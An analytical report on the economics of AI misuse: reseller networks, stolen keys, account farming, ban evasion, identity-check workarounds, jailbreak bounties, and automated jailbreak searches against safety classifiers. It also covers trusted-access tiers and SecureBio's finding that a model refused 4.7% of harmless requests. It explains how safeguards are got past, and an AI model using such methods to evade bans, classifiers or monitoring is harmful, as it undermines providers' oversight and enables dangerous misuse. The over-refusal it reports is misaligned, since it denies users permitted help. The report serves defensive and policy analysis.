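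Some resellers have other income. A reseller can charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheaper one. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by CISPA, a German research centre. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the real model scored about 84%. Chinese developers also told Qian that some resellers earn most of their profit by selling records of their customers' conversations, though nobody has verified how common this is. A reseller with such income can afford to lose accounts faster.

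### Stolen keys and logins

A thief who takes over someone else's account doesn't need to register a new one. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for usage he hadn't authorised. At one cent a request, that would be 2.5 million requests. Another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud.

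Thieves often get into accounts using malware that copies secrets such as API keys and session tokens from a victim's browser. Session tokens are small files that keep a person logged in, so an attacker who copies a valid one can skip the login page and any second check, such as a code sent to a phone. Kirk's team at Okta analysed stolen data posted on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of working session tokens for technology and AI companies, along with dozens of working API keys.

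Banning an account is a poor response when its key or session has been stolen, because the account belongs to an honest customer who may depend on it. The provider can instead cancel the key or end the session and leave the account open. The thief then needs another key or session, which a service that sells stolen tokens in bulk may be able to supply within minutes.

Besides setting a spending cap, customers can make a key work only from their own internet addresses. Okta also recommends replacing permanent API keys with credentials that expire after a short time. A reseller can't build a stable service on a credential that stops working within the hour, although malware that stays on the victim's machine could keep supplying new ones.

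### How quickly do sellers recover?

Anthropic found that in reseller networks, such as one with more than 20,000 accounts, a new account replaced each banned one. Qian writes that when bans cut off a reseller's access, its suppliers can help set up a replacement within hours.

The trade survived the mass bans of early 2026. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported in October that the trade had expanded rapidly. Growth alone doesn't prove that bans have no effect, because demand for Claude also grew and the market might have grown faster without them. Prices are better evidence, because discounts should have shrunk if bans had made accounts scarce. In July, Okta still found services charging 5% to 15% of the official price.

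The most detailed evidence on how such a market responds to a mass ban comes from Twitter. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months buying about 121,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants, with Twitter's permission, at a median price of four cents each. Twitter's ordinary enforcement, which looked for accounts that sent spam, eventually caught only 8% of those left unused.

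The researchers looked for patterns in how the merchants registered accounts, such as how their software made up names and how fast it filled in the sign-up form. They used these patterns to find several million fake accounts, including many the merchants had not yet sold. Twitter then closed an estimated 95% of the accounts the 27 merchants had registered.

The researchers immediately ordered another 14,067 accounts from the ten merchants they believed had the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90% of them. "All of the stock got suspended ... Not just mine", one merchant complained. Two weeks later, the researchers bought 6,879 more, and only 54% had already been suspended when they were delivered.

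Measured per working account, the takedown raised the price tenfold for a short time and left it at about double after two weeks, even though the merchants barely changed their prices or delivery times. A buyer who pays four cents per account and finds that one in ten works is paying 40 cents for each working account. Two weeks later, when 46% worked, that figure was about nine cents. Merchants who replaced dead accounts for free would have absorbed some of the increase themselves.

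Twitter also suspended few accounts by mistake. The owners of only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter judged 93% of those requests to be fraudulent. Thomas and colleagues estimated that about six in every 100,000 suspensions were wrong. Anthropic's bans lead to appeals more than 40 times as often as Twitter's suspensions did. One likely reason is that many of the fake Twitter accounts were unused in a merchant's stock, whereas someone is more often trying to use a banned Claude account.

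### What makes an account expensive

Since sellers can restock within weeks, a provider has to make each new account more expensive to get lasting results. Thomas and colleagues found that confirming an email address raised the average price of a Twitter account from 3 cents to 4.7 cents. When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, it blocked 92% of the sellers' sign-up attempts, though they could try again. Phone verification had a larger effect. Facebook accounts cost about 10 cents if they weren't phone-verified and 45 cents to $1.50 if they were.

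The price of passing a phone check depends on the country. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of what sellers charge to receive the verification text an online service sends to a new user. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. It was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia.

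If a service accepts phone numbers from any country, an attacker only has to pay the price of a number from the cheapest one. When Russia banned registration by third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries. An AI provider could refuse numbers from countries where they are very cheap, but it would lose honest customers there.

The phone numbers sold for verifying accounts also vary in quality. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the kind of SIM. Many services recognise and reject virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM looks like any other customer's.

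These prices cover only one text message. An account with an AI provider may also require a payment card, a plausible internet address and, in some cases, an identity document. Reliable prices for complete accounts are hard to find. One seller quoted Okta $40 for an account with an AI video service, but the offer was misleading and the seller had a history of cheating customers.

Okta recommends that AI providers require a passkey, a login credential tied to a particular device, when someone opens an account. It has not seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells this technology, and fraudsters may not have needed to defeat it while other services don't require it. Automated sign-up fraud is common. At one AI video company with a free trial, Okta logged more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. Kirk says this took a month, while Okta's technical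 post says about three years, so the daily rate could be anywhere from about 100 to 3,500.

### What bans add to one expensive attack

Bans matter most against attacks that need many requests. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated attack on Anthropic's safeguard classifiers that took about 660,000 queries and cost $330. The attack used accounts exempt from bans. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, expect that repeated flags would get a standard account banned.

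If the provider banned each account after 100 queries, an ordinary attacker would need 6,600 accounts. At an assumed $5 each, these would cost $33,000, or 100 times as much as the queries. The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Price of one account | Ban after 1,000 queries | Ban after 100 queries | Ban after 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | $172 | $1,716 | $8,580 |
| $5 | $3,300 | $33,000 | $165,000 |
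| $30 | $19,800 | $198,000 | $990,000 |

The lowest account price is the cost of a US phone check in the Cambridge index. The highest is close to what an attacker might pay per account if a real person had to pass an identity check. Enforcement adds less to the attacker's costs than the queries do when accounts are cheap and bans are slow. If accounts are expensive and bans are fast, the attack costs too much for most individuals and small groups, though a government could still afford it.

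An attacker could try to avoid these costs by buying access from a reseller, which would then lose the accounts instead. A reseller charging a tenth of the list price couldn't afford these losses for long, so it would have to raise its price or drop the customer. Stolen keys would also be cheaper than new accounts, but the attacker would need thousands of them if each one stopped working after 100 queries. If 6,600 accounts all made similar requests, the provider would have a good chance of recognising them as one operation, and could then ban the remaining accounts before they reached 100 queries.

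### Identity checks and hired people

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian calls Anthropic the first major consumer AI platform to check identity this closely. In principle, the check makes a ban much harder to escape, because a banned person can't change their face as easily as their phone number.

Resellers can get around an identity check by using AI tools to generate a convincing document and a moving face to match. If the provider detects these, resellers can pay real people to take the check. Qian reports, partly from informal conversations, that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit them. Middlemen did something similar with Worldcoin, a project that registered people by scanning their irises. They collected scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30.

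If a hired person costs the same, the check still helps somewhat. A reseller charging a tenth of a cent per request would need 30,000 requests to recover the cost of a $30 account, compared with 5,000 for a $5 account, so the provider would have much longer to notice the account before it became profitable. This works only if the provider remembers who has already passed the check. Otherwise one recruit could verify 50 accounts, cutting the cost to 60 cents each.

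People hired to provide their faces and documents for opening a Claude account may not understand the risk. Qian warns that the buyer can reuse these to open fraudulent bank accounts, and the people who provided them would face the legal consequences.

An identity document also doesn't establish everything the provider wants to know. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes a policy, effective 12 November, that excludes people and businesses in unsupported regions such as China, as well as companies elsewhere controlled by owners in those regions. A passport shows citizenship, but not where someone is or who owns their company. Some users said Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified with a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude.

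Identity checks make mistaken bans worse for honest users. Today, a user banned by mistake can often open another account. If the ban is tied to their identity, an appeal may be the only way back, so a provider that relies on identity checks needs a better appeals process than one that relies on phone numbers.

### Banning the whole network

When a provider closes a reseller's accounts one at a time, the reseller can replace each one, and its customers may not notice. According to Okta, the more sophisticated services also use software that connects to models from several providers, so they can keep working when one provider closes their accounts.

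If a provider closes every account in a network at once, the reseller has no other accounts to switch to on that service. Replacing 20,000 accounts at $5 each would cost $100,000, and the reseller would have to raise much of that money while it had little to sell. Ideally, the provider would also close accounts that haven't been used yet. The Twitter researchers could find such accounts because they looked at how merchants registered them instead of waiting for spam.

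The advantage fades as merchants restock, so the provider has to apply the same tests to new registrations. Thomas and colleagues recommended this to Twitter and began working with the company on it. Merchants will change their software in response, but that takes work. During the ten-month study, most of the merchants the researchers followed longest changed their registration patterns only occasionally.

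A provider can also close off the sources of cheap accounts. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the types it says fraudsters exploited most often. A provider can't do this alone when another company supplies the credit. Poison Claude's free credit came from AWS, so tighter checks on Anthropic's own accounts would not have stopped it.

A single mistake can affect more people when a provider bans whole networks of accounts. If a provider wrongly decides that a university's accounts belong to one reseller, it could lock out thousands of students. Even a correct ban will cut off people who meant no harm. Kirk points out that some resellers have such professional websites that their customers may not realise they are breaking the AI provider's terms.

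## When does one new exploit matter more than a million cheap attempts?

Banning an account does little against someone who needs only one dangerous answer and gets it before the ban. If that answer can do enough harm, preventing it matters more than stopping a great deal of spam and fraud. This is the main reason for providers to pay people to look for exploits that no attacker has used yet.

### Comparing expected losses

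Suppose that abusers make a million cheap attempts on a model in a year, that 1% succeed, and that each success does $50 of harm. The expected loss is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × $50 = $500,000

Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that someone will use a new exploit that year to cause a $10 billion catastrophe. The expected loss from that is

0.001 × $10,000,000,000 = $10,000,000

With these invented numbers, the new exploit causes 20 times as much harm on average as the million cheap attempts. It is also harder to manage, because the provider would see no catastrophe in 999 years out of 1,000 and so could hardly tell from experience whether its precautions were working.

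A million attempts is a small number for a large provider. The dating-app studio alone sent 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Twenty million attempts with the same success rate and harm per success would do as much harm as the catastrophe.

To decide where to spend its next dollar, the provider also needs to know how much of each loss that dollar would prevent. If a year's work on bans halved the cheap abuse, it would save $250,000. The same money spent on red teaming would save $1 million if it cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, but only $100,000 if it cut it by a hundredth.

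The least certain number is the 0.1%. It combines at least three guesses: how likely a capable and malicious person is to find a working exploit, how likely the model is to give him something he couldn't have got elsewhere, and how likely the resulting attack is to succeed. Small errors in each guess multiply:

| Chance at each of the three steps | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
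| 1 in 30 | 1 in 27,000 | about $370,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| 3 in 10 | 27 in 1,000 | $270 million |

The figure for the new exploit is lower than the figure for the cheap attempts in the top row and 540 times as high in the bottom row. Someone who thought the three rows equally likely would use their average, about $93 million, so uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution. But nearly all of that average comes from the bottom row, which nobody has the data to confirm or rule out. Averaging this way would also let a provider justify almost any spending by imagining a large enough disaster.

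The break-even point may be easier to argue about. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the new exploit outweighs the million cheap attempts when it raises the chance of a catastrophe by more than 1 in 20,000. That seems far too high an estimate for a model that can write a convincing romance scam but knows little about weapons, but not for one that can break into well-defended computer systems by itself.

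### When a ban comes too late

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's strongest models, lists the cyber catastrophes that OpenAI plans for. They include an exploit that spreads by itself between machines running a widely used system, an attack on industrial controls, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. Closing an attacker's account does not stop a self-spreading program that has already been released.

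But producing such a program takes more than one question and answer. OpenAI had Astra search for unknown flaws in a well-protected browser without expert guidance, and the model took 29 hours to build its first working attack. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke an operating system's defences within 12 hours. A provider that notices such work within an hour or two can close the account before the attacker has a working attack. A provider that reviews flagged accounts the next day would be too late to stop the attack on the operating system. The attacker can also save partial results and continue from another account.

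For biological weapons, OpenAI says it is less concerned about one answer getting past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many steps. It therefore relies on refusals, blocks and bans together to slow the attacker down. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, and it is more convincing for a novice than for an expert, who might be stuck on only one step.

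A ban may delay a determined attacker only briefly, as a case in Anthropic's September misuse report shows. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a grant application for research that would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through the life-science platform that sent refused prompts to a competitor. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays that connected the platform to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

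Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the original application, while the ban only interrupted the platform. Claude later helped edit papers from the same research, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains. For work like this, a provider depends heavily on its filters, so a new way past them would matter a great deal.

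### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's early tests of its classifiers show that a search that finds no jailbreak is hard to interpret. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. If one of them had won the top reward, Anthropic would have paid about $5 per hour of testing.

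In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration system to the public, and it withstood attacks for five days. In total, 339 people had over 300,000 exchanges with it. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. At an illustrative price of two cents a request, all of that traffic would have cost about $6,000.

The first result was weaker evidence of security than it may have seemed. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random, 3,000 hours without one is consistent with finding one every 1,000 hours on average. A small team could put in 1,000 hours in a few months.

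Experts now need more time to break the safeguards on some models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. A red-teamer needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that broke the first model's biological safeguards. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, but by the time of the report it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

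The two models come from the best-defended field, so they show how much a developer can achieve rather than what is typical. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in a December 2025 talk that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that his team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The earlier test took seven hours, but it concerned biology rather than hacking, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards got worse.

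Seven hours of an expert's time costs $1,400 at an assumed rate of $200 an hour. Many criminals could afford that if they could find an expert willing to do the work.

Companies have raised the rewards they offer for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for one that worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount to the first person to get answers to five biology questions with a single prompt in a new chat, without setting off moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the programme permanent.

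| Programme | What the tester had to do | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype classifiers | Answers to ten questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A verified universal jailbreak | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | One prompt that works on five questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | A universal jailbreak for a set biology challenge | $50,000 |

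Closing one such jailbreak is worth $50,000 if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by only one in 200,000. A reward of that size may still be too small to attract good testers. A tester who charges $150 an hour and thinks he has a one in five chance of winning would break even at about 67 hours of work.

OpenAI's programme is private, and participants sign a confidentiality agreement. This stops a working jailbreak from spreading before OpenAI can fix it, but it also means outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for the results. OpenAI did not say in its July announcement whether anyone had won. Anthropic has opened a separate programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5.

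Providers can make expert testing more efficient by showing testers how the defences work. OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal rules on biological misuse, the reasoning of its safety monitors, and models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off some enforcement during the tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers the company's classifier scores, so they could see which changes brought an attack closer to working. An attacker who sees only refusals would need longer to find the same weakness.

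### How a new method becomes a cheap one

The red-teamer who broke a model in ten minutes was that fast because someone else had already discovered and published the method. One organisation can also discover a method and then reuse it. The AI lab that ran more than 12,000 trial requests before its larger campaign did both. At two cents a request, the trials would have cost about $240, which adds about a fortieth of a cent to each exchange in a campaign of a million.

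Several organisations may also end up with the same method. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek both recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by carrying a reference to it into a new session. They may have found this method independently, learned it from each other or got it from a third party. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked a related approach by preventing new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before Claude's reasoning. A change like this works however an attacker words the request, so it should outlast a filter for particular prompts.

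Methods of attacking with AI spread too. By September 2026, every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, including lone individuals, was letting AI run attacks largely by itself, as the state-sponsored spies of November 2025 had done. Anyone could download software that reproduced much of the spies' set-up.

The first expected-loss comparison therefore leaves out part of the harm from a new exploit. Suppose a new jailbreak becomes public and raises the success rate of the million cheap attempts from 1% to 10%. The loss from those attempts rises from $500,000 to $5 million, even if nobody uses the jailbreak for a catastrophe. A red team that finds the jailbreak first also prevents some of this later mass abuse.

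### The case against looking for new exploits

Red teaming can direct money towards whatever testers find interesting. A bounty for a universal biology jailbreak pays nothing to someone who shows that a model with an ordinary companion prompt can run 4,700 fake dating profiles. Finding a new attack also does more for a researcher's reputation than reporting that an old one still works. If a provider judges its safety team by how many new techniques the team finds, the team will probably neglect the abuse customers encounter most.

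Real attackers may also never use the exploits testers find, because switching to another model can be easier than finding a new exploit. When strong safeguards stopped Zhipu from collecting Fable's cyber skills, its staff switched to an older Claude model and another company's model, which they thought were less protected. A researcher working on dangerous strains of bird flu used some of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked the work.

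A jailbreak can get a lot of attention and still be of little use to an attacker. Eduard Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that a researcher published examples of an apparent bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not produced some of the outputs and the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content. That review is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic could recognise successful attacks it had failed to block.

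The value of discovering an exploit depends on whether attackers would have found the same one. Suppose a model has 1,000 weaknesses that are equally hard to find, and the red team fixes 20 of them. When an attacker finds one of the original 1,000, it will still work 98% of the time. If a few weaknesses are much easier to find than the rest, both sides will find those first, and fixing 20 could remove most of the risk from attackers with small budgets. In FAR.AI's tests of weaker models, random search and FAR.AI's expert did best in the same fields, which supports the second case, but nobody has shown that it holds for the strongest models.

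Some findings also go unfixed. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on the day of its release. Hall's company, 0DIN, runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, so it benefits from showing that many exist. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 the following month, which suggests that 0DIN's were narrower or that Anthropic had fixed them by then. Still, paying for more discoveries makes little sense while known jailbreaks remain unfixed. Severity scores would help a provider decide which to fix first. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its scoring scheme with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

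### Filters have to learn from something

Hall's figures also show that the number of known jailbreaks that worked fell from 130 for Opus 4.7 to 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. Improvements like this are the main reply to the case against focusing on novel exploits. A developer can get the examples a filter needs by waiting for attackers or by finding new attacks first. Waiting does little harm when the attack is a spam template, but the first successful weapons jailbreak might be the one that does the damage.

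OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra are the best recent evidence that a model can learn from discovered attacks. OpenAI had other AI models write prompts that could jailbreak its earlier models, then measured how often each model gave a safe answer without the help of separate classifiers:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Severe violence | 48.3% | 98.3% |
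| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The older model was bound to do badly, because the attackers had practised on models like it. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose work OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data, so they test whether Astra had simply memorised the attacks. In high-risk biology, Astra failed on 2.7% of all prompts. Even if every failure came from the unfamiliar half, it resisted 94.6% of that half. By the same calculation, it resisted at least 83% of the unfamiliar cyber prompts.

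Astra had therefore learned something that carried over to a new attacker. But that attacker may have used some of the same techniques as the others, so the test doesn't show how Astra would respond to a technique that none of them had tried.

Known exploits remain useful for testing new models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company checks each new model against the jailbreaks it found in earlier testing. Because the company trains each model anew, a weakness fixed in one can return in the next, and an attacker with an old list of prompts could find it within minutes. OpenAI found no significant return of old weaknesses in Astra. These tests protect against commodity attacks, but they depend on earlier searches for new exploits.

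### When AI runs the search

Until recently, finding a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model mostly required a skilled person with plenty of time. Software now does more of this work. The Star reports that when one AI system refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, UK AISI used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and the system eventually gave a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. In February 2026, UK AISI also introduced the automated attack that took about 660,000 queries to defeat Anthropic's classifiers.

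These searches have made fixed tricks less important. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* ran automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and had three other models vote on each apparent success. Attacks that only disguised a request, for example by encoding it, almost never worked any more. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers. A provider that tests only a fixed list of old prompts would miss most of the attacks that still work.

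Automated search also makes lack of skill less of an obstacle for attackers. A novice who would need weeks to develop a new jailbreak by hand might only need to run someone else's program, so a few hours of computing could replace the seven hours of expert time. UK AISI's researchers had to invent and build their method, but later users can skip that work if the program becomes public.

Providers can run the same kind of search with large advantages. One part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra used about 200,000 hours on A100 graphics processors or their equivalent, counting only the model under attack. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $400,000, nearly 30 times FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200. The attackers in this testing could also read the model's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards apply. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI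 added protections against them.

Four outside companies then tested the model and its safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria required a jailbreak to unlock behaviour that OpenAI forbids while leaving the model able to do the work well. The companies could see which layer had blocked each attempt, which an ordinary customer couldn't. OpenAI nonetheless expects universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind, and says it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

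Attackers need to find only one weakness that the provider missed, so the provider can lose even with a larger budget. But monitoring can catch attackers while they are still sending large numbers of queries to find that weakness. Once they succeed, they may need only a handful of requests, and their traffic will look much like anyone else's. For the most dangerous uses, banning attackers during the search is therefore far more useful than banning them afterwards.

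If attackers and red teams search with similar AI models, they are also more likely to find the same weaknesses, as software researchers increasingly do. Each exploit the red team closes would then be more likely to be one an attacker was about to find, but the provider would have less time to fix it.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities for vetted users

Some requests are dangerous from one person and useful from another, and no filter can tell them apart from the text alone. A security engineer may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and an attacker may need the same exploit to break into a system. Blocking both requests takes a valuable tool away from defenders, but allowing both lets the attacker get the exploit without a jailbreak.

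SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured this trade-off for OpenAI. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Trusted-access programmes try to reduce this problem by giving vetted users more permissive safeguards. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all keep their most capable cyber configurations behind separate levels of access.

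OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak Blue, makes a large difference to what Astra will do:

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit to demonstrate a flaw | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attacks to test a system | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The percentages show how often Astra completed the task. Vetted users don't get help with everything. In another test, covering a wider range of cyber tasks, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests. OpenAI also keeps monitoring these users. Individuals must verify their identity and turn on stronger account protection, because anyone who took over a trusted account would get its privileges too.

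OpenAI runs a similar programme for biology, open to organisations whose purpose and oversight it has reviewed. Anthropic also concluded, from two cases in its misuse report, that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities. In those cases, Claude helped researchers study or redesign toxins. The biological classifier let most of this work through, as intended, because it targets known weapons that a novice might copy, and the researchers were designing new molecules that could become medicines or poisons.

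Restricting access reduces risk partly because fewer users means fewer potential attackers. Suppose one user in ten million would try to cause a catastrophe. A service with 500 million users would have about 50 such people, while a random group of 10,000 would have about one chance in a thousand of including even one. But applicants are not a random group, since someone planning an attack has a strong reason to apply. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the quality of the vetting. Anthropic has seen no attempts at illicit distillation against its Mythos models, which is weak evidence that restriction helps, although far fewer people could have tried.

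The trusted access programme leaves the dangerous capability in the public model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a good enough universal jailbreak would give an unvetted Fable customer much of what the vetted partners have. The more a provider relies on trusted access, the more useful such a jailbreak is to the people it has turned away, so the provider still has to look for new exploits in the public version.

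Providers can also vary access without a formal programme. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of requests that could serve either attackers or defenders. OpenAI can therefore use monitoring to restrict an account before it has enough evidence for a ban, and an honest user flagged by mistake loses some answers rather than the whole account. OpenAI may also invite users of higher-risk accounts to apply for trusted access.

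Vetting is hardest when the potential attacker is a government. A state laboratory can supply real scientists, a real address and a plausible medical purpose. Even an honest applicant may be wrong about what the work is for. Anthropic points to the Soviet biological weapons programme, where thousands of researchers worked without knowing the overall aim. Independent researchers, by contrast, may have good intentions but no institution to confirm them.
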